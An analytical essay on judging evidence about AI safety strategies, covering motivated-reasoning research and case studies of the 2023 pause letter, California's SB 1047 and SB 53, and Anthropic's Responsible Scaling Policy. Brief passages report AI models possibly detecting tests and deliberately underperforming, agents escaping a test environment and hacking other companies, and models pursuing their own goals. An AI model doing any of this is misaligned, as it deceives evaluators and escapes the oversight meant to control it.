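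Later research has supported biased assimilation much more strongly than this polarization. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, and again found polarization when people reported how their attitudes to the death penalty had changed, though people may misjudge how much they have changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent.

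The original experiment also gave every student the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group that had seen something else. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) randomly gave people different evidence. In one experiment, 287 supporters and 395 opponents of the death penalty read two reports, each finding that it reduced crime, increased crime or had no clear effect. People who read two reports that it reduced crime believed in deterrence more than those who read two reports that it increased crime, by about one point on a seven-point scale among both supporters and opponents.

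Some participants read one report on each side, as in 1979, and also said they had moved further apart. The original result was therefore repeatable but misleading. Guess and Coppock also ran experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, though only 11 were statistically significant. These are averages, so some individuals may still have moved the other way.

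Support for the death penalty changed less than beliefs about deterrence. Between the two extremes of evidence, support differed by about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. This may be reasonable, since people can support or oppose the death penalty for reasons other than deterrence. But it would be a problem in an organization whose only reason for running a campaign is that it works. Its staff might accept some of the evidence that the campaign isn't working and still not change the plan.

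### Motives or prior beliefs

It can be reasonable to think better of a study because it agrees with you. Suppose a director is 90 percent sure that a strategy works and hires an evaluator who is equally likely to be perfectly accurate or to be guessing at random. If the evaluator reports that the strategy works, the director should put the chance that the evaluator is accurate at 64 percent. If the evaluator reports that it fails, the director should put that chance at 17 percent. A critic who is 90 percent sure that the strategy fails should reverse these figures, putting the chance at 17 percent after a report that it works and 64 percent after a report that it fails.

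Neither of them has to want a particular answer. The director's confidence should still fall from 90 to 75 percent after the bad report. This resembles Guess and Coppock's finding that people criticised unwelcome evidence but still moved their views towards it.

Hutmacher and colleagues call this observational equivalence, meaning that both explanations fit the same observations. It affects Schultze and colleagues' experiments too, because students who chose a division presumably had some reason to think it would do well. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that scholars now mostly agree a successful test has to manipulate people's motives experimentally.

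In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which messages give no evidence of whether their source is truthful. He asked people for an answer they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. He then told them that the true answer was higher or lower, and they judged whether the source of that message was truthful. Someone without a motive should trust both messages equally, whatever they believed beforehand. In a companion study, *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), people's trust shifted by about 5 percentage points depending on what they wanted to believe about their politics or themselves, but they didn't trust a message more merely because it was good news. For an AI safety organization, this suggests that hoping AI is safe may distort judgment less than wanting to have been right about it.

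Other researchers have given people a new motive to favour one side. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), who gave over 600 Americans a fake personality test and then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Team members were more willing to accept statements that flattered their own team, such as a claim that Spain had more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the assignment was random, differences in prior knowledge could not explain this.

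The most relevant experiment for campaigners is in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025). It relies on the principle that the order in which someone learns two pieces of information should not affect their final belief. In the first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot proposals and learned which party's politicians supported them, either before or after reading a reason for or against. The endorsements strongly influenced people, but the order made no detectable difference, so there was no sign that party loyalty had distorted how they read the reasons.

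In the second study, another 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against each proposal. Little and Nunnari chose the side at random and revealed it either before or after people read four pieces of information. When people learned their side after reading, those arguing in favour put their chance of voting for the proposal about 7 percentage points higher than those arguing against. The gap was nearly 12 points when they learned it before reading. Everyone wrote an argument, so the writing alone can't explain the extra 5 points. Knowing which side they had to defend seems to have changed how people read the information.

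These participants spent a few minutes arguing for a small bonus, about proposals that most had no stake in. Professional campaigners argue for years, but they usually choose a side they already believe in, so the size of the effect may differ for them. Still, the experiment gives organizations a good reason to have new reports read by someone who doesn't yet know which conclusion they will have to defend.

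Hiring analytical people may help, though the evidence conflicts. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up with political beliefs closer to those that unbiased updating would produce. Hutmacher and colleagues cite other studies in which skilled reasoners used their abilities to defend what they already believed.

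### Why AI safety results are hard to read

Advocates for AI safety have few cases to learn from, because their plans depend mostly on a handful of governments and companies. They also have no control group, so if Parliament debates AI after a protest, nobody can observe what it would have done without the protest. A treaty might take years to negotiate, and by then elections, accidents and new AI systems will also have influenced the outcome. Researchers can sometimes compare similar districts or randomise which legislators receive a letter, but they can't do either for a worldwide treaty.

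Safety evaluations are more controlled, but a reassuring result can still have several explanations. If a model fails to carry out a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to bring the ability out, or the model may have detected the test and deliberately performed below its ability. A company under pressure to release the model has a reason to prefer the first explanation.

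The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that safety work has succeeded. Suppose the yearly risk is 2 percent without the work and 1 percent with it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 82 percent without the work and 90 percent with it, so that outcome is only about 1.1 times as likely if the work has halved the risk.

Some theories of change make matters worse because they can explain both success and failure. A campaign's organisers can conclude that they are winning the argument if a minister praises the campaign, and that it has become too big to ignore if the minister attacks it. A critic of safety frameworks can likewise treat a company's kept promise as proof that it demanded too little, and a broken one as proof that such promises are worthless. Either reading might be right in a particular case, but someone who would take both outcomes as support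 for their view learns nothing from whichever one occurs.

### A test before looking at the result

A reader can test any such strategy by stating in advance which result would count against it. If one possible result would count in its favour, another must count against it, because probability theory requires today's estimate to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each result is.

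Suppose a group thinks there is a 50 percent chance that open letters influence AI companies. It is about to send one and thinks there is a 60 percent chance of a substantive reply. If a reply would raise its estimate to 70 percent, silence has to lower it to 20 percent, because 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. A group that plans to dismiss silence and stay at 50 percent is inconsistent. Its later estimate would average 62 percent, so even before sending the letter, it expects to end up more confident than it is now.

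When a group says what result would lower its confidence in a strategy, it has to be specific enough for someone else to recognise that result. "The campaign loses momentum" is too vague, because the organisers can decide later what momentum means. "Fewer than five of the 40 legislators we contact agree to a meeting by June" is much better, provided the group has some reason to expect more than five if the strategy works. Such a result need not end the campaign by itself. If the group can't name any result that would lower its confidence, it shouldn't present a favourable result as evidence.

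People can also use a version of the test after the result is known. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which some participants judged the quality of a study's methods without knowing its results. An organization could do the same by removing the findings from an evaluation and asking a colleague how much the method could show. If the colleague thinks the method is sound, the organization will find it harder to dismiss the evaluation over its findings.

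## What the AI safety campaigns of 2023 to 2025 showed

Campaigners rarely say beforehand which result would count against them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to pause for six months, and none did. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, then signed a lighter one a year later. In 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposed ban on state AI laws. People still disagree about what these results meant, but documents that the campaigners and their opponents wrote before they knew the outcomes show who changed their account afterwards.

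### The letter that asked for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* came out on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI companies to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for "at least 6 months", and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. It also listed slower measures, such as new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, outside audits and liability for harm. More than 30,000 people signed it.

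Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said the "central hope" was that the competing companies would stop and work out together how to proceed more safely. It said other measures would take longer than six months, but the letter could "help channel the political will" for them. So the pause was the main aim, and pressure for regulation was a second aim that the institute had also stated in advance.

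No company paused. Within days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to commit to the idea, as Mollman (2023) reported. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged the result that September, telling its newsletter readers that the pause had never materialized and the race between companies had, if anything, intensified.

Its leaders still considered the letter a success. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that his "key goal" had been to make people feel safe discussing a slowdown. He said he had never expected an immediate pause and was overwhelmed by how quickly senators and the public took up the subject. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed the letter, described it in a way that sounds like learning by acting. "We wanted to see how people responded," he said in the Future of Life Institute's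 *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and he found the results mind-blowing. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director, said a British summit on AI safety was now the best hope of slowing AI down. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) called this "a subtle reframing" of the original goal.

Did they move the goalposts? Partly, I'd say, if this were a column; the documents allow a more exact answer.

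Tegmark could hope for a pause without expecting one, so that part of his account fits what the institute wrote in March. His "key goal" of opening a conversation is harder to reconcile with the institute's earlier "central hope" of a pause.

The people who signed have a better defence. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), wrote to 143 early signatories and heard back from 37, well before the six months were up. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a pause when they signed. They wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, push regulators to act, or get the public to pay attention. One computer scientist, Moshe Vardi, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but the respondents gave these motives before the pause had failed, so they can't have invented them to excuse the failure. Elon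 Musk, the best-known signatory, also said in June that he hadn't thought anyone would agree to the pause (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*).

This defence has a cost, though. If hardly anyone expected companies to accept the demand, their refusal could teach the campaign very little.

Critics thought the letter had failed or done damage. Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the pause was "more like a firing gun", because companies sped up. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they would need. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what the technology could do. After six months, even the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed, complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action" and noted that no new laws had passed.

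A separate objection is that pausing in 2023 would have been a mistake even if companies had agreed to it. Some people who want AI development to stop at a later, more dangerous point argue that a 2023 pause would have kept researchers from studying newer models while barely reducing risk. One reply is that the main benefit of a short pause would have been to make later pauses easier to arrange. People who disagree about this would judge the campaign differently even if they agreed about its effects.

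### What happened to the idea of slowing down

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) conceded in *The Pause Letter* that companies had sped up, but listed signs of political progress. President Biden had ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed a declaration at the British summit, and the European Parliament had passed the EU's AI Act. These are poor evidence for the letter's influence. The institute said in March 2023 that it had already been supporting the AI Act, so the letter can't have started that law, though it may have affected the final text. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a pessimistic review by someone in the AI safety community, complains that the new administration opposed or undid many developments the writer had counted as good signs.

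In autumn 2025 the institute went further and published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety described the signatories, who included five Nobel laureates, as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement has no deadline. That suits a demand for a lasting ban, but it also means there is no date by which people can judge that the statement has failed.

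On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control, and said that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

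The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for an actual slowdown that September, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

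People who think the 2023 letter changed what people could say can point out that an idea once held mainly by outsiders now had the support of people running the companies. This also counts against Hoffman's warning, because over a thousand developers asked for a way to slow down despite any credibility the 2023 organisers had lost with them.

But the employees had more recent reasons for concern. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traced the change of mood to disclosures that year. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June it disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its code. A week before the letter, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies.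 These events might have led to the employees' letter even if nobody had called for a pause in 2023.

The new letter's use of "pacing" rather than "pause" doesn't settle the question either, since a critic can say that the 2023 letter had made "pause" a word insiders wouldn't sign, and a supporter can say that it made "pacing" sound moderate. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Thezvi thought the organisers had been right to write "pacing" and avoid words like "pause" and "shutdown". One OpenAI employee who signed the new letter called it the first of its kind that they found "meaningfully reasonable", which suggests that the 2023 letter had not won them over.

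Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, thought the employees' letter still played down the risk. The signatories disagreed among themselves too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. As with the 2023 letter, a long list of names is much stronger evidence that many people wanted to send a message than that they wanted the same policy.

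### How little the outcome says about the letter

One theory about the 2023 letter is that it opened a debate that would otherwise have started much later, and another is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have started the debate anyway. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the earlier events happened. The last column is for someone who at first thought the two theories equally likely.

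| Event | Chance if the letter opened the debate | Chance if the debate was coming anyway | Confidence that the letter opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company pauses within six months | 98% | 99% | 50% |
| Governments hold hearings and a summit within a year | 90% | 75% | 54% |
| Over 1,000 AI company employees ask for ways to slow AI in 2026 | 35% | 30% | 58% |

Three years of events raise this person's confidence from 50 to 58 percent. The absence of a pause, which critics cite most often, makes almost no difference because both theories predicted it. The hearings and the summit, which supporters cite most often, are only 1.2 times as likely if the letter opened the debate. Other people would choose other numbers, but only a much larger difference between the two columns would justify the confidence either side has expressed.

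Evidence about how officials made their decisions could change the estimate more. Suppose the staff who organised the Senate hearings testified that the letter had prompted them, and that this testimony was 50 percent likely if the letter opened the debate and 10 percent likely if it did not. The testimony would raise the estimated probability that the letter opened the debate from 58 to 87 percent. The institute did report one direct effect at the time, when the UN agency UNESCO used the letter to urge governments to act faster on its AI ethics principles. That connects the letter to a statement by an international body, but it doesn't show that the letter led to a law.

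### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California had a more specific proposal. In 2023 State Senator Scott Wiener outlined a law under which AI companies would test their most advanced models, tell the state how they would respond to any dangers, and face "strong liability for damages caused by foreseeable safety risks", according to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. In February 2024 he introduced the full bill, SB 1047. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, his office's announcement, described the bill's aim as "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" for developers of models that cost over $100 million to train. It also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who wanted "legislation with real teeth".

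By August the bill required developers to publish and follow safety plans, take reasonable care to avoid causing catastrophes, and be able to shut down models under their control. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) summarised the arguments. Opponents said the bill rested on alarmist fantasies and would hurt small developers and openly shared models. Supporters replied that it mostly turned companies' existing promises into law, and that amendments had dealt with worries about open models.

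The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Newsom also appointed experts to advise the state on AI. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, reporting of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

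| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No |

SB 53 therefore kept most of the disclosure rules and dropped most of the limits on what a company could do. Of the aims of 2023 and 2024, it partly achieved testing and disclosure but left out new liability.

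### Whether the defeat helped

Most supporters of SB 1047 began describing the veto as a partial success on the day it happened. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback but said that the debate had "dramatically advanced the issue of AI safety on the international stage". Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, said it had inspired a national movement. *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* urged supporters to post their disappointment online because politicians would consider it when deciding on later bills. But Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called the veto a loss for everyone except the technology companies.

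The fullest account from the losing side is on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous supporters of the bill. It ended with the advice to "plan so that all paths lead to victory". That attitude is understandable after a defeat, but people who believe every outcome leads to victory can't learn from the outcome they get.

Fortunately, the same post made some predictions that events could contradict:

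- It expected a policy victory the next year, or in one of the years after. SB 53 passed the next year.
- It reported a common warning among supporters that SB 1047 was the best deal the industry would ever get, and that the next bill would be much harsher. SB 53 was milder.
- It compared Newsom's search for better regulation to O. J. Simpson's vow to find the real killer. Newsom's experts went on to write the report behind SB 53.

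So the post correctly predicted that a law would follow but was wrong about how. It also quoted Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047 and suggested breaking it into smaller pieces, such as transparency rules or whistleblower protections. The post expressed doubt that any opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill. But SB 53 was close to what Ball had suggested, and Newsom, the one opponent whose signature the sponsors needed, signed it. Ball later joined OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier", so opposing SB 1047 did not commit him to opposing every kind of control over AI.

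These events support the claim that SB 1047's defeat led to SB 53, since the expert group was formed because of the veto. They do not show that the defeat was useful, because California might have had the same law a year earlier if the sponsors had proposed something like SB 53 in the first place.

Independent observers Kohler and Klaus gave some support to this criticism. They thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its first version included arguably unnecessary provisions, such as penalties for perjury, and unfamiliar legal language that could have affected open models. Amendments removed much of this, but by then opponents had begun to organise. One of them opened *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* with "We won!" and warned that the fight was not over. In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which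 had campaigned against SB 1047, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

The industry would have had a reason to set up that fund even without SB 1047, because by 2025 legislators across the country were proposing AI bills on many subjects. Records of when the donors began planning, and which bills they discussed, would help to show whether SB 1047 prompted it. The best evidence on whether the bill's defeat made SB 53 possible would come from Newsom's office. If his staff told the sponsors in early 2024 that he would sign a transparency bill, the fight over SB 1047 delayed one by a year. If they rejected any bill on AI catastrophes until the campaign made inaction embarrassing, the fight was probably necessary. Newsom did write in his veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI threats, though politicians often compliment bills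 they veto.

Astral Codex Ten also proposed a test of whether the opponents had been right about the bill's costs. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI companies' share prices by about a third of the damage investors expected from the bill. Four large AI stocks rose by about 0.5 percent on average, the same as the overall market. This is decent evidence against the most extreme warnings, since a bill that would have cost these companies 15 percent of their value should have produced a jump of about 5 percent. It can't rule out a cost of 1 percent, which would have moved prices by only a third of a percent, and it provides very little evidence about small private companies.

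Later events partly support both readings. New York enacted a law on the most advanced AI systems in December 2025, and Illinois had followed by September 2026. This fits Calvin's claim about a national movement. However, both states could copy a law that had already passed, so their laws are not evidence that a failed bill had to come first.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of the three laws, including Bores, Gounardes and Wiener, asked AI companies to negotiate a framework for pacing their work that outsiders could verify. They considered coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe, and expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener had said that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". He still supported legislation, and the statement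 says that the framework should not replace government action. But the request suggests that the sponsors did not think their laws were enough. That supports the critics who call SB 53 weak, although SB 1047 would not have controlled the pace of AI development either.

### The fight over a federal ban on state laws

In 2025, opponents of state AI laws tried to get Congress to block them. Their argument had already been part of the fight over SB 1047. Kohler and Klaus reported in October 2024 that the bill's opponents feared "a tangle of overlapping state rules" and thought California was intruding on the federal government's responsibility for national security. Wiener's office had argued when it introduced the bill that California had to act because Congress was paralysed.

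In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. AI safety groups joined state attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety advocates and musicians in campaigning for Congress to remove the ban, so it was unusually easy to check whether the campaign achieved its aim. In the Senate, supporters of the ban first tied it to federal money for broadband, then negotiated a five-year compromise that collapsed within days. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

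AI safety advocates could reasonably claim this campaign as a victory. Unlike the pause campaign, it fully achieved its goal, and without it California might have been unable to enforce SB 53. It was also some evidence that worries about AI could unite people who agreed on little else.

Critics can answer that AI safety groups were a small part of the coalition and that the other members might have won without them. Many governors and attorneys general objected to losing their states' powers, whatever they thought about AI catastrophes. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose withdrawal ended the compromise, had been particularly concerned about laws protecting children and musicians. Removing the ban also added no new protection.

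The 99 to 1 Senate vote overstates opposition to the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed. The House vote similarly overstates support, because members were voting on the whole budget. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said afterwards that she had voted for the budget without knowing it contained the ban.

The ban's supporters tried to put a similar measure into the annual defence bill, and failed again in December 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety.

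That exemption would test the coalition much better than the 99 to 1 vote did. Child-safety advocates would have less reason to oppose a ban that spared their own laws. If they and the governors still fought it to protect rules about catastrophic risk, AI safety groups could claim to have persuaded their allies. If they dropped out, the victory in July 2025 would look more like a temporary overlap of interests. Lobbying records could also show whether senators turned against the 2025 ban after hearing from safety groups or had already decided to oppose it.

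By the summer of 2026, the politics had changed for reasons mostly unrelated to either side's campaign. Nolan reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting the release of advanced models, including suspending two Anthropic models for several weeks. Axios linked the administration's new role as gatekeeper to the hacking abilities that Anthropic had disclosed in April. This makes it harder to argue that the federal government would always put speed first, but it doesn't vindicate the campaign for state laws, because federal officials who want to control AI themselves may be just as keen to stop the states from doing it.

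## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from promise to revision

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who had defended such policies in 2023, was right that a single company could revise its policy quickly. But the largest revision, which he led after joining Anthropic, removed the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

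### The promise and its escape clause

The first version of the policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which paired levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say that these frameworks served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

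Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But a footnote contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic broadened it in the second version of the policy. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and it would then also press the US government to regulate. The pause commitment had therefore become conditional on competitors' behaviour 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

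| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets capability levels, required safeguards and the pause commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Makes tests and safeguards more flexible, widens the escape clause, adds a threshold for AI that advances AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two, adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
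| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment, adds Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Rewrites the AI research threshold, limits who sees fully unredacted Risk Reports |

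Some of the early changes look like ordinary learning. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had kept teams running tests instead of improving them. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests kept changing. Both reasons are sensible, but the changes left more to the company's own judgment.

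The May 2025 change is harder to assess. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put its ASL-3 protections into effect. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards, than through theft by an insider. The argument may well be correct, but Anthropic found the standard too demanding just as it had to meet it.

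### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

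Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The company also took on new duties. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. If the company goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety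 Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

Anthropic still says it will delay development if necessary in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead in building a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. The other is when all its competitors at that level can make a strong case that their models are safe. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation has arisen.

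### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he lists three original goals: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

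He thinks the policy achieved some of what he wanted. He believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks by people seeking chemical or biological weapons. Researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy. Much of the work was getting cooperation from people across the company, who had different managers and disagreed about what was dangerous. Engineers had to fit the filters into the product and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Someone also had to judge requests for exemptions and make sure that partners offering the models on other platforms used the same filters.

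A published goal gave staff a common priority. So did a published report on the safeguards, because staff who wanted to loosen a filter knew they would have to explain the change in the next update. This small audience cost discouraged careless changes without preventing justified ones. Karnofsky is still unsure whether jailbreak resistance deserved all the effort it received.

Karnofsky considers the effect on security mixed. Anthropic worked hard on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the files that store what it has learned. He calls this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected duller work that would have protected it against many other attacks. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights,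 which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower bar in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the new controls.

The next levels were much harder to reach. People generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. As a result, the goal no longer created urgency. Teams could pursue long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

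The threat of a pause also affected how the company judged its models. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could have severely damaged Anthropic and, in Karnofsky's view, done little good for anyone else. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. His unusual frankness about his own employer makes his account more believable, but the account also supports a change he had spent a year arguing for.

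One of these decisions was close. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The timing may be a coincidence, since the rewrite had been under way for a year. Anthropic had also already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by models clearly more capable than Opus 4.6's predecessor. But its staff were bound to notice a threshold's faults most when a model was approaching it.

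Karnofsky also complained that people treated the policy as a "sacred cow". He had always expected to revise it, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious design if he had known people would consider any loosening dishonourable. He started pressing for the new version in February 2025 and wishes it had come much sooner. He wants people to scrutinise whether revisions are good changes, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself.

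His main lesson is that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He says, for example, that he would run a five-kilometre race faster if he were trying for a personal record than for a world record.

### The grey zone

When METR first proposed scaling policies, it suggested that a careful company might sometimes continue because its rivals had not stopped. The company would then have to say openly that its own models posed an immediate risk of catastrophe. Karnofsky now thinks this plan relied too much on tests giving clear answers. He expects companies to spend a long time in a "grey zone", where they can't make a good case that the risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high.

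Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to activate its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model would not help people produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite significant effort to find out, including a well-funded randomized controlled trial. In February 2026 Karnofsky described the trial's results as forthcoming, so his readers had to rely on his account of what it had failed to settle.

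An example with invented numbers shows how wide the zone can be. Suppose a company will pause unless it can put the chance that a model is dangerous below 5 percent, governments will act only if the evidence puts it above 80 percent, and the current estimate is 30 percent. Few tests of AI systems are informative enough to move the estimate to either threshold. Lowering it to 5 percent would take a result about eight times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one, and raising it to 80 percent would take a result about nine times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one.

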